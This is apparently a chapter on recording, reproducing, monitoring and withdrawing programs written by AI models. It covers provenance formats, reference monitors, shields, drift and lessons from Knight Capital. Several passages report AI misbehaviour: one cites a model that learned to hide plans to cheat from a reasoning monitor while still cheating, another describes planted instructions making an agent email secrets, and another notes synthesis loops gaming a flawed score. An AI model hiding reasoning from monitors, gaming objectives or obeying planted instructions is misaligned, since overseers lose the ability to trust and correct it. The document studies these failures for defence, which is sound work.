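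A bill of materials for a pure program normally leaves out the synthesizer, the model that wrote the program, because it is not in the package. Some bill-of-materials formats can describe models, but mainly as components of a product. TODO Group therefore discusses an "AI bill of materials" that would record which model was used, what instructions it was given and how people reviewed the result. Its scope and terminology are still unsettled.

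OpenFab, an experimental tool presented to the group in June 2026, shows how such a record could work. It turns a request into a specification with criteria that software can check, writes the code, runs the checks and signs a record if they pass. It can then require approval from a set number of people before anyone merges the code. The record accompanies the code, so an outsider can verify it without the platform that originally hosted the code.

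Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more general. Its Secure Software Development Framework of 2022 recommends collecting and sharing provenance data for every component of a release, for example in a bill of materials. The supplement for generative AI, Special Publication 800-218A of 2024, mainly covers model development. It treats source code written by people and by models the same way, on the assumption that developers should evaluate all code before using it. This is sensible advice for testing, but it doesn't cover what an operator should record about a synthesis loop.

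### Tracing lines and sessions

The main open format for tracing model-written lines is *Agent Trace* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor. It records whether a human, a model or both wrote a range of lines, and can include the model's identifier and a link to the conversation that produced them. The specification, dated January 2026, is version 0.1.0 and is a request for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's supporters, and Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams that want better traceability.

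Line-by-line attribution is most useful in files that people and models edit together. In a code-based policy, a model usually wrote every line, so the link to the conversation is the valuable part. That link may point to a vendor's server, and it becomes useless if the vendor deletes the conversation. The format also has no signature field. Its example identifies a block of lines by an eight-character MurmurHash3 value, which works for finding lines that have moved. But the function does not resist forgery and this value has only about 4.3 billion possibilities, so a computer can easily find different lines with the same value.

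Smaller projects have added signatures. agentdiff signs records that show which agent and model wrote which lines and include an excerpt from the prompt. The draft *Predicate Specification* (2026) extends in-toto to link a revision's hash to the model, its instructions and any human approval. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* explains that a label in a commit message isn't enough for autonomous agents, because whoever writes the message can put anything there. It recommends signing with the identity of the automated build job instead.

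Birkholz and colleagues propose a format that records the whole session, with entries for messages, tool calls and their results, the model's reasoning, and system events. The record must name the model and its provider, and it can name the recording tool separately from the agent. The format is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and its second version dates from August 2026. When the first version came out, Birkholz and colleagues had not yet used real sessions to test the part that attributes lines of code.

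Their draft also deals with signers who backdate entries, or who later disown a record by claiming their key was stolen. It proposes registering the record with a transparency log, an append-only list run by someone other than the signer. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for individual actions by agents.

Many existing logs are just long lists of events. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. The OpenTelemetry project has defined conventions for logging model calls, but these do not show which earlier result led to which later change.

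Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, try to recover those connections afterwards. Their system turns a log into a graph of tool calls and the files or values that pass between them. Let K(eⱼ) be the set of names and identifiers for an output eⱼ of call j. The system draws an edge to a later call i if one of those identifiers appears in the call's arguments:

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅, with j < i.

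For a synthesis run, this could connect a failed chart to the revision that followed it. Weaker evidence, such as a shared search term, produces only a candidate edge. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, which the system marks to distinguish them from exact matches. Wu and colleagues have labelled the 234 true connections in ten logs but have not finished their evaluation.

Reconstruction is useful for old logs, but it cannot restore an entry that nobody recorded. An operator designing a new synthesis loop can store each version's parent and the feedback that prompted the revision. A tree search like the one Lou and colleagues used needs the parent anyway.

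### Why a synthesis run is hard to repeat

A conventional build can be designed so that two people who compile the same source with the same tools get identical files. If the files' hashes match, neither machine added anything the other did not. This comparison is rarely possible for a synthesis run, because the same specification and model can produce a different program each time.

One cause is sampling. A model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software selects a token at random with probability

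pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at temperature 0 the software simply selects that token.

Even at temperature 0, the output can vary, because computers round after each addition and so the order of addition can affect the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a different order of addition can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ. Trooskens and colleagues generated their programs at temperature 0, and they cite earlier work in which accuracy at that setting varied by up to 15% between runs.

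Servers make this worse by processing several customers' requests together, since the number of requests can affect the order in which numbers are added. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After he made the calculations independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the model, and one speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

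Customers of a hosted model cannot make this change themselves. The provider may also alter the software around the model or withdraw the model, after which no outsider can repeat the run. An operator who needs repeatable synthesis should use an open-weight model, keep a copy of the weights and the surrounding software, and record the random seeds for both the search and the model.

But an outsider can repeat most of a synthesis run without calling the model. If the operator stored the model's responses, the outsider can extract each candidate and run the same tests on it. The candidates are ordinary programs, so their results are repeatable under the right conditions, and the outsider can check the reported scores. The outsider can also check whether the selection rule picks the released program. In the search for cache rules, the released program differed from the version that the loop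 selected.

It remains uncertain whether the named model wrote the stored responses. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this for open-weight models. While the model writes, the host stores a compact fingerprint of its activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier later runs the same model over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences. In the published tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The verifier needs the model's weights, so only the provider of a closed model, or an auditor to whom it gives access, could run this check. A genuine fingerprint also does not rule out that the operator ran the model many other times and discarded the results.

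### Thompson's compiler

All of these checks depend on software that may itself be compromised. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, with two hidden additions. When it compiles the system's login program, it makes that program accept a secret password. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it inserts both additions again. The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and they will survive in every later compiler built with the compromised one. Reading the source code of the login program or the compiler won't reveal them.

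A code-based policy faces a similar danger. Reviewers read its Python source, but the interpreter and libraries run it, and a compromised interpreter could approve a request because it contains a particular patient number. According to SLSA, the SolarWinds attackers put an implant on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build. A signed record can be accurate in every field even when the program it describes came from a compromised toolchain.

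David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler T to test a suspect compiler A, whose source code is S.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B₁, should behave as S specifies, although its machine instructions will differ from A's.
2. Compile S again with B₁ to get B₂.
3. Compile S with A to get A′, and compare A′ with B₂ bit by bit.

If S is A's true source and A contains no hidden addition, then A and B₁ are two versions of the same compiler, so their outputs from S, A′ and B₂, should be identical. A hidden addition in A would make the outputs differ unless T contains a matching one. The method requires compilation to be repeatable. It shows only that the compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read the source.

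The method works for the compilers that build an interpreter, but not for the synthesizer, because two honest models will write different programs from the same specification. Sabotage is harder to hide in a synthesizer's output than it was in Thompson's compiler, because the output is source code and reviewers can examine all of its code and data. An operator can also have an unrelated model write a second program and compare the two programs' decisions on a wide range of inputs. If only the second program rejects a BMI of 280, the disagreement shows that the first is missing a check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different models often make the same mistakes.

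### What a full record costs

Storage is a minor expense. If each of 256 rounds produced 100,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the complete text would be about 100 megabytes. Keeping the records confidential is harder. Prompts may contain trade secrets or passwords, and the insurer's failed test cases may contain patients' charts. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a model's reasoning can also include sensitive inferences, for example about someone's health, that were not in the original data.

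The operator can publish only the hashes and show the full record to an auditor in confidence. But anyone can recover a short entry, such as a patient's BMI, by hashing every plausible value until one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the operator needs to add a long random value to each short entry before hashing it, and keep that random value secret.

Deleting personal data can conflict with proving that a record is intact, because removing one line from a signed file invalidates the signature. One solution is to hash each entry separately and sign the list of hashes. The operator can then delete the text of an entry, keep its hash, and still prove that nobody altered the rest. A proposal presented at the IETF similarly aims to remove a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the log.

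Birkholz and colleagues list minimum retention periods for logs, from six months under the EU's AI Act to 30 months for US federal cloud services, and recommend at least 12 months. A period that starts when the session ends is too short for a synthesis record, because the program may run for years. The operator should keep the record for as long as any copy of the program is in service, and then for as long as someone might dispute one of the program's decisions.

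There is a strong case for keeping the synthesizer's reasoning as evidence of why a rule exists, but using it to score the synthesizer can make it less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide those plans and went on cheating. An operator who only calls a hosted model does not train it, but can create a similar effect by discarding every candidate program whose reasoning looks suspicious. The remaining programs will include those whose faults the model didn't mention.

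If a monitor finds a written plan to cheat in the synthesizer's reasoning, the operator should stop the run and investigate. The pipeline should not send the monitor's objection back to the synthesizer as feedback and continue until the monitor no longer objects. Some providers encrypt their models' reasoning. The operator can store the encrypted text, but an auditor will need the provider's cooperation to read it.

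## Monitoring the program in service and deciding when to review it again

A provenance record covers a program up to its release. The invoices, prices and interfaces the program works with keep changing after that, so the operator needs new evidence from the program's daily operation.

### What to watch

The simplest check is whether the approved program is still the one running. The host can repeat its hash comparison every hour, including the libraries and settings. If any hash differs, the host should stop the program before anyone investigates why.

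A program also uses its permissions more predictably than a model does. If the invoice program read two database tables and contacted one bank address in all its trial runs, an attempt to read a third table should raise an alarm, even if the program has permission to read it. The operator can remove permissions that the program never uses, but should wait a full year first, because a rule that applies only in December won't use its permissions until then.

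Inputs unlike those in the tests are a sign that the test results may no longer apply. The operator can store the range of each field in the test cases and flag any invoice outside it. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, but some of those will send the program down branches it seldom takes. Suppose a branch ran on a share p of the test cases. Among n new cases of the same kind, chance alone will rarely push its share above

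p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 2% and n = 1,000, this limit is about 3.3%, so 60 cases out of 1,000 in one day would be a good reason to investigate. A branch that no test reached should raise an alarm the first time it runs.

Outcomes are the best evidence, but they arrive late and someone has to check them. If an auditor checks 30 random decisions a day and a fault affects 10% of all decisions, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding a wrong one on the first day. If the fault affects 1%, the chance is 26%, and it takes ten days to reach 95%. Complaints may come sooner, but few suppliers report overpayments.

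The operator also has to keep each action within stated limits. Monitoring alone is not enough, because a payment is hard to reverse once it has left the bank.

### A reference monitor at work

A reference monitor stands between the agent and everything the agent can affect. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe one for model-run agents in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They first presented it in February 2026 as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS) and have since renamed it FORGE. The operator writes the rules in Datalog, a logic language whose queries always finish, so the monitor always returns a decision.

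If an invoice program asked to pay a supplier $8,000, the check would go as follows:

1. Code inserted at the point where payments leave the program holds the request.
2. The monitor identifies the event that led to the request and waits until its record of earlier events is complete up to that point.
3. It collects facts about the action (the amount and payee), the requester's identity and the earlier events on which the request depends, such as an approval. It verifies the requester's credentials itself.
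4. It evaluates the rules on these facts.
5. If any rule denies the payment, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason, even if another rule allows it. If a rule allows the payment and none denies it, the monitor releases it. If no rule applies, it follows a default, which for payments should be refusal.

The monitor is guaranteed to block every forbidden action only if every route to the outside passes through it and the facts it receives are correct. FORGE, for example, does not cover a program that opens a raw network connection.

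*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised compliance with the rules from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the monitored runs. A 93% score is consistent with no violations only if the score also counted something besides forbidden actions, perhaps unfinished tasks. The current version of the work reports smaller gains, measured as task success in simulated customer service. Averaged over three models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

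Nearly all of the airline gain came from tasks in which the monitor blocked something. On those tasks, success rose by 31 percentage points, because the model could read the reason for the refusal and try something else. A code-based policy does not get this benefit, because it can respond to a refusal only in ways that someone has coded. If no branch handles the refusal, the invoice program might repeat the request forever, crash halfway through a batch or, worst of all, mark the invoice as paid. Before release, testers can look for such faults by having the monitor refuse each kind of action at least once.

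The steps up to the verdict do carry over, and they are fast enough. With 32 agents running at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds per request. That would add about 16% to the decision time of a program that takes 4.5 milliseconds per decision. In a separate test with a fixed record of events, the monitor handled about 24,000 requests a second, enough for roughly a hundred such programs.

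Tracking what an action depends on should work better for code than for a model. A model's monitor has to assume that each output depends on every earlier message in the context. One strict rule, which forbade any consequential action after the model had read untrusted content, cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. In a program, the operator can trace exactly which values went into a payment, so a similar rule would block fewer legitimate payments.

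The check may need to go in a different place. FORGE attaches to the tool calls of several agent frameworks and to two common Python libraries for web requests, but a code-based policy may write directly to a file or database. *ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system, where a monitor can cover actions that never pass through an agent framework. Another option is to protect each tool separately, as Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues do in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. They translate a company's documents ahead of time into guard code for each tool, which runs before each use. A guard inside a payment function would check a program's requests as well as a model's.

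### Shields and fallback controllers

Refusing an action works when doing nothing is safe, but a moving robot keeps moving if the monitor refuses its next command. A shield therefore replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Let W be the set of states from which the shield can always avoid harm. The shield accepts an action if every state it could lead to is in W, and otherwise chooses an action that meets this condition.

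Suppose a cart approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at rate b. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so W contains the states in which the cart is at least that far from the wall. At 2 metres per second, with b = 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 2 metres. If the program makes ten decisions a second and its command at 2.1 metres from the wall is to hold this speed, the cart will be 1.9 metres away at the next decision and unable to stop in time, so the shield brakes now. A monitor that only forbade touching the wall would have let the cart continue until it could no longer avoid a crash.

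A fallback controller takes over completely until conditions are normal again. Engineers often call this design the Simplex architecture. The main program can be long, or consist of fitted numbers that nobody can interpret, because the safety proof covers only the fallback and the rule for switching to it. The fallback doesn't have to do the job well, and for the cart it only has to brake and wait.

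The proof depends on assumptions about the world. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the cart needs 4 metres to stop. The operator can assume the floor is always wet, but the fallback will then take over more often than necessary. Stopping is not always safe either. A program that doses insulin might fall back to a fixed rate chosen by a doctor, while an invoice program can usually hold the payment and accept an occasional late fee.

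The log should record each intervention by the shield, and the program should receive the action actually taken, or its record of past actions will be wrong. If interventions rise from one a day to forty, the program needs a new review, even if the shield is still preventing every accident.

### Unchanged code in a changed world

A program can become wrong without any change to its code, which engineers call drift. Suppose a supplier's electronic form shows a total that includes 20% tax, and the supplier then redesigns the form to show the tax in a separate field and exclude it from the total. The invoice program still reads only the total, so it pays $1,000 instead of $1,200. The program does not crash, and the reference monitor allows the payment because the amount is ordinary and within every limit. If 40 offices run copies of the program and each receives 50 such invoices a day, the company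 makes 2,000 wrong payments on the first day.

A price change may only cause a nuisance. If the program refers delivery charges above $500 to a person and rising fuel prices push ordinary charges to $520, it will refer nearly all of them. A changed interface can do more damage, for example if a bank's payment service starts to read amounts as cents instead of dollars.

A model-run agent sometimes adapts to such changes because it looks up a service's documentation before using the service. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns logs of an agent's runs into a mostly fixed workflow and removes these lookups because no later step uses their output. El Yadouni and Li warn that the workflow can then behave wrongly, without an error, when an interface changes in a way the agent would have handled. Their system does not monitor for such changes, and they have not measured how long its workflows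 stay valid.

Silent errors are common enough to matter. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote programs for 84 tasks it had not yet carried out. In 32 tasks, a program failed in a way the system could detect, and in another 10 a program returned a wrong answer without any error.

Checks on the program's assumptions can catch some drift. Before each day's work, the program can compare the form's fields with the list its reviewers approved, and the new tax field would make this comparison fail. It can also check whether the amounts on an invoice add up. A one-dollar test payment to the operator's own account would reveal a bank's switch from dollars to cents, which the other two checks would miss.

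### Finding the faulty line by replay

Suppose nobody made those checks and the supplier complains about a $200 shortfall. This is the relevant part of the program:

```
1  total = form["total"]
2  due = total - credits(form["supplier"])
3  if due <= 0:
4      return hold(form)
5  if due <= 10000:
6      return pay(form["supplier"], due)
7  return refer(form)
```

Investigators first rerun the same version on the logged form and the logged value for the supplier's credits, with payments disconnected. It again returns a decision to pay $1,000, so the logged inputs and this code are enough to explain the error. They then replay a pre-redesign invoice for the same goods and compare the two traces.

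| Line | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | total = 1,200 | total = 1,000 |
| 2 | due = 1,200 | due = 1,000 |
| 6 | pays 1,200 | pays 1,000 |

The values first differ on line 1. If the investigators replace 1,000 with 1,200 there and let the program continue, it pays the right amount, so the later lines did not cause the error. Line 1 was correct when its reviewers approved it, but the field it reads now means something else.

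The investigators can then run a corrected version on every logged invoice. For invoices since the redesign, the changed decisions show which suppliers to repay. Decisions on older invoices should stay the same. If the correction adds tax to the old forms too, the replay will show thousands of overpayments before any money is sent.

Replay could not have detected the error, because on its own it only repeats the wrong answer. It is also less exact for robots. In *RegHarness*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 741 pairs of simulator runs. The two runs in each pair had the same program, starting scene and random seed, but in 76 pairs they ended differently. A single successful replay is therefore weak evidence that a correction to a robot's program worked.

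### Handing over unfamiliar cases

A program should hand over a case it has no rule for. El Yadouni and Li tested this in a simulator of everyday apps, using requests for money through the payment service Venmo. In three recorded runs, an agent had made 34 calls, roughly half of them to read documentation, while the compiled workflow needed 11.

They then allowed the workflow only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in two of the runs, and tested it on the third. They did this for each run in turn, with seven checks on the final state each time. The workflow passed 15 of the 21 checks: all seven on two runs, and one on the other. In that run, the recipient was not in the user's list of Venmo friends, and the agent had originally found them in the phone's contacts. Neither of the other runs had searched there, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money, and it was right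 to stop rather than guess.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers only one task. El Yadouni and Li translated the workflow into simulator calls by hand and wrote the rules for interpreting each request. In the compiled workflow, a model chooses which address book to search, so it may determine who receives the request.

The system refused to compile a second task, which used songs from a to-do list to update a Spotify playlist. The logs recorded the calls for viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one under a single name, so the system could not determine whether to add or remove songs. Refusal was sensible because a wrong guess would have damaged the user's playlist. But without a refusal rate for all 56 recurring tasks in the benchmark, it is hard to judge how useful the system would be.

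An operator must also decide who receives the case. In Ni and colleagues' system, SkillCache, a model takes over only the step that failed, and the rest of the program continues. This happened in 11 of 481 runs. The approach is efficient, but nobody has reviewed what the model does in place of the program, so an operator should allow it only for reversible steps. Other cases should go to a person.

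People can handle only a limited number of referred cases. At 13,000 decisions a minute, a program that refers one in a thousand produces 13 cases a minute, about twice as many as one person can handle. When the queue is full, the program should hold further cases, and someone should find out why there are so many. Referral also works only for cases the program can recognise. It would never have referred the redesigned form, because nothing in its code distinguished that form from the old one.

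### Monitoring bounded model calls

When a program calls a model for a narrow task, methods for monitoring models are useful again for that call. In Trooskens and colleagues' design, a filter first searches the input for planted instructions. It caught 95.8% of the attacks in a test with only 30 inputs. Their check for leaks of the model's prompt caught just 12.5% in simulation. They recommend watching for gradual changes in the values the model extracts, but have not measured them over a long period.

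The insurance program could check the model's reading of BMI by calculating BMI itself from the height and weight in database fields. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a patient who weighs 76 kilograms and is 1.65 metres tall has a BMI of 27.9. If the model misread this as 38, the calculation would expose the error, but a range check would miss it.

To detect a change in the model, the operator can send it the same 100 charts every morning and compare its answers with the correct ones. If it usually gets 98 right and one day gets 90, the provider has probably changed something. The program's hash would stay the same, because the model is outside the package.

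The reference monitor can also apply stricter rules to values that come from a model. For example, it could block any payment whose payee a model read from an outside document. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar rule on an agent with access to secret files. Planted instructions made the agent email secrets to an outsider in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, and in none when the monitor enforced the rule.

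### Programs that change in service

Some operators let a model rewrite or extend the program after release. Trooskens and colleagues propose that a model regenerate whichever part performs badly. The results from service then become the score for a new synthesis loop, which may optimize a flawed objective. For example, if the operator measures the share of invoices handled without a person, a new version can improve the score by no longer referring doubtful invoices to a person.

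Other systems keep a skill library of code that an agent can reuse in later tasks. SkillCache adds to such a library automatically. After an agent completes a request, a model turns the record of the run into programs, with written instructions for any steps that need judgment. SkillCache then checks that values pass correctly between the programs, that each program parses or builds, and that the whole sequence runs on the original inputs.

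These checks show that the stored programs run, but not that their answers are right. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original runs averaged only 0.54 out of 1, and the system does not use the scores, so it can store a method that never worked. The checks also use only the original request's values. Three sets of stored programs passed with such values written into their code, but gave wrong answers when Ni and colleagues changed the request.

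Creating the programs for all 87 tasks with Sonnet cost $67, less than a dollar each, and the savings covered that cost after about one reuse. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time would cost far more than creating a program, so operators will be tempted to skip the review.

RegHarness is stricter about which code it keeps. It controls a simulated robot arm using code that a model writes one step at a time. To test a step, the system resets the scene, replays the steps it has already accepted and runs the new one. It keeps the step only if the run ends without errors, a verifier judges that the step succeeded and an auditor recommends keeping it. The verifier and the auditor both run on the same language model that writes the code, so they may miss the same mistakes.

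Between runs, a coding agent studies the failures and proposes changes to the shared skills and rules. Each change has a switch that is off by default. With the switch off, the new version must be byte-for-byte equivalent to the old one. The change must also pass tests and withstand an attempt by other agents to find fault with it. Liu and colleagues decide which switches to turn on. In one round they accepted 41 of 55 changes.

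The table shows how many of 180 simulated trials succeeded.

| | Original control loop | RegHarness control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original skills | 71 | 105 |
| Refined skills | 135 | 158 |

The original system also had a mode that tested one step at a time but kept a step even if it was still failing when its attempts ran out. In this mode, 46% of the steps it kept had never passed verification, and only 46 trials succeeded. The mode also differed from RegHarness in other ways, so the unverified steps may not explain the whole gap.

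The reported gain from refined skills is probably somewhat too high, because a third of the trials used starting positions on which Liu and colleagues had developed the changes. On a real robot, RegHarness succeeded in 28 of 45 trials and the original system in 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Safeguards can also cause failures. In three trials with the original skills, a check for empty grippers rejected a grasp that had lifted the bowl.

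The switches would suit other code-based policies, because reviewers can read each change separately and operators can turn it off if it causes trouble. But 41 switches have about two trillion possible combinations, so besides testing each change alone, the operator has to test the exact combination that will go into service and treat any other combination as a new version.

### Which changes need a new review

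A full review repeats everything done before the first release, including a reading of the whole program against its specification and a withheld test with new cases. In a partial review, someone reads the changed part and the code that depends on it, and the pipeline repeats all automated checks. The operator also runs the old and new versions on recent inputs, and a person examines every decision that differs. A reasonable schedule would be:

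| Change | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New objective, specification or permission | Full | Earlier approval was for a different task or a smaller possible harm |
| Whole program regenerated from the same specification | Full | The model may have written a different program |
| New fitted numbers in a controller | Full, mainly through tests | The numbers determine most of the behaviour |
| One function rewritten, or one skill added or switched on | Partial | Reviewers can identify the code that depends on it |
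| New library or interpreter version | Partial | The program's text is the same, but its results may differ |
| New model or prompt for a bounded call | Partial, with known cases | The extracted values may change |
| Form, price or interface changed outside the program | Partial, starting with the rules that use it | A correct rule may now be wrong |
| Setting changed within a range that reviewers approved | None | The approval already covers it |
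| Comments or layout changed, with identical parsed code | None | The program's decisions stay the same |
| Another copy for the same kind of input | None, if all hashes match | It is the same program |

Reviewers should expand a partial review to a full one if they cannot tell what depends on the change, which is likely for a function that many skills share. Automatic repairs should follow the same review schedule, even if the model labels its change as minor.

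Comparing the old and new versions' decisions on recent inputs saves reviewers much of the reading. If a new version changes 140 of last month's 100,000 decisions, a person can check all 140 in an afternoon. Reviewers still need to read the changed code, because the comparison cannot cover cases that did not occur last month. Small changes also add up, so the operator should order a full review after perhaps ten partial ones, or after a year. By then, nobody may have read all of the current program.

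Some alarms, such as a sustained rise in unfamiliar inputs, referrals or interventions by a shield, warrant a review even when there is no known change. If the program has already caused serious harm, the operator should stop it before reviewing it.

### Withdrawing copies

An operator who finds a dangerous fault has to stop every copy of the program, including copies on forgotten machines. The best preparation is to keep passwords and bank credentials out of the program. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the program never needs to hold one. If all payments work this way, the operator can stop every copy of a faulty version from making payments, wherever it runs, by blocking that version at the monitor. Trading firms' kill switches similarly cut off a program's access to the market.

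The monitor must be able to identify which version of the program is making a request. A password identifies only the account, and a faulty copy of the program may have the same password as a corrected one. To distinguish them, the software that starts the program can check the program's hash and then issue a temporary credential tied to that hash.

Copies that act only on their own machine need a different method, such as a permit that expires. The program stops unless it has a recent signed permit, and the operator stops renewing permits for the faulty version. A program that makes 13,000 decisions a minute can still make up to 780,000 under a one-hour permit, so fast programs need shorter permits. But if permits last only a minute, a brief failure of the permit server will stop every copy. Permits can stop forgotten copies, but a determined user who controls the machine can delete the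 check.

Once the copies have stopped, the fallback or an earlier version can take over, if the earlier version does not have the same fault. The operator should check for half-finished transactions and replay past decisions to find those that need correcting. The operator should also add the faulty version's hash to a list of blocked versions, so that nobody restores it from a backup.

Skill libraries make withdrawal harder because one faulty function may be part of many programs, each with its own hash. When Ni and colleagues gave programs compiled with Claude Opus 4.8 to three open-weight models, the models' average scores rose by 0.16 to 0.25. People therefore have good reason to share such code, and a library needs a record of which programs contain each function and who has received them. SkillCache does not remove stored programs when a skill or its surroundings change, which Ni and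 colleagues leave for future work.

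## How finance, aviation and gambling oversee programs that act

In 2012, long before language models could write programs, a faulty copy of a program on a forgotten machine cost an American stockbroking firm more than $460 million. Trading firms, aircraft makers and casinos have for decades used programs that act without a person approving each step, and their regulators oversee these programs in quite different ways.

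| Field | What people examine | Who examines it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The firm's tests, its limits on orders and its means of stopping | The firm itself; the regulator mainly after something goes wrong | Before release, during trading and once a year |
| Aircraft | Requirements, code, tests and the tools that produced them | The developer, independent checkers and the aviation authority | Before certification and after changes |
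| Gambling machines | Source code and the files built from it | A private laboratory, then the state regulator | Before the first bet and before most changes, with file checks in service |

### Limits on trading programs

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow Article 17 of MiFID II, the main directive on financial markets, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supplies the details. Each firm tests its own algorithms. The regulation has separate articles on the general method, conformance testing, test environments and controlled deployment. Under controlled deployment, a new algorithm starts with preset limits on, for example, the number and value of its orders and the number of exchanges it may use.

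During trading, the firm's systems must block orders whose price or size is out of range. A throttle must also disable a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated person turns it on again. Staff watch trading in real time and must receive alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades or stop the program from sending new orders, so the firm has to cut the program off as well.

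In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers because other traders' orders reach the exchanges through them. According to the SEC's settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker must have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

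Neither set of rules requires a regulator to approve the code. Most of the controls operate between the program and the market, like a reference monitor, so they work the same way regardless of who wrote it.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a new scheme for small investors' orders. Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had written new code for the scheme. The code ran on SMARS, a router that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

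Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this count to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would have kept trading indefinitely if switched on.

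Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent out millions of orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

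From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, managers noticed a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

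Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because the new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

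The fault came from combining an old function, a reused flag and one server that the technician missed, so a reviewer could have read the new code carefully and found nothing wrong with it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Comparing the hashes of the files on the eight servers would have provided this check in seconds. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A monitor could have enforced the safety property that the shares traded for an order never exceed the order's size. The eighth server violated this property soon after filling its first order.

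The case also shows why an operator should test a return to the previous version before relying on it. Knight's old software was safe only while no incoming order carried the reused flag, but the engineers reasonably assumed it was safe because it had run for years.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight corrected that system and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. A synthesis loop encourages the same narrow response, because the synthesizer receives one failing case and can pass the test by adding a branch for it.

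Limits at the point of action, throttles and stop procedures all suit code-based policies, but they are less useful when the harm is hard to measure in money. Knight's error produced an enormous position within minutes, while an insurance program that wrongly approves one patient in a thousand may stay within every spending limit.

The annual review is harder to transfer because it requires the firm to know which systems it runs. Knight's compliance staff started listing its systems in 2011 but did not add one important trading desk until July 2012. An operator whose models write several new programs a week can't keep such a list by hand and should have the release pipeline produce it.

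### The dispute over source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the US, once proposed to go further and get access to the code itself. It published the first version in December 2015 and a revision, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), eleven months later. Registered firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep repositories of their source code and make them available to CFTC staff, according to *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

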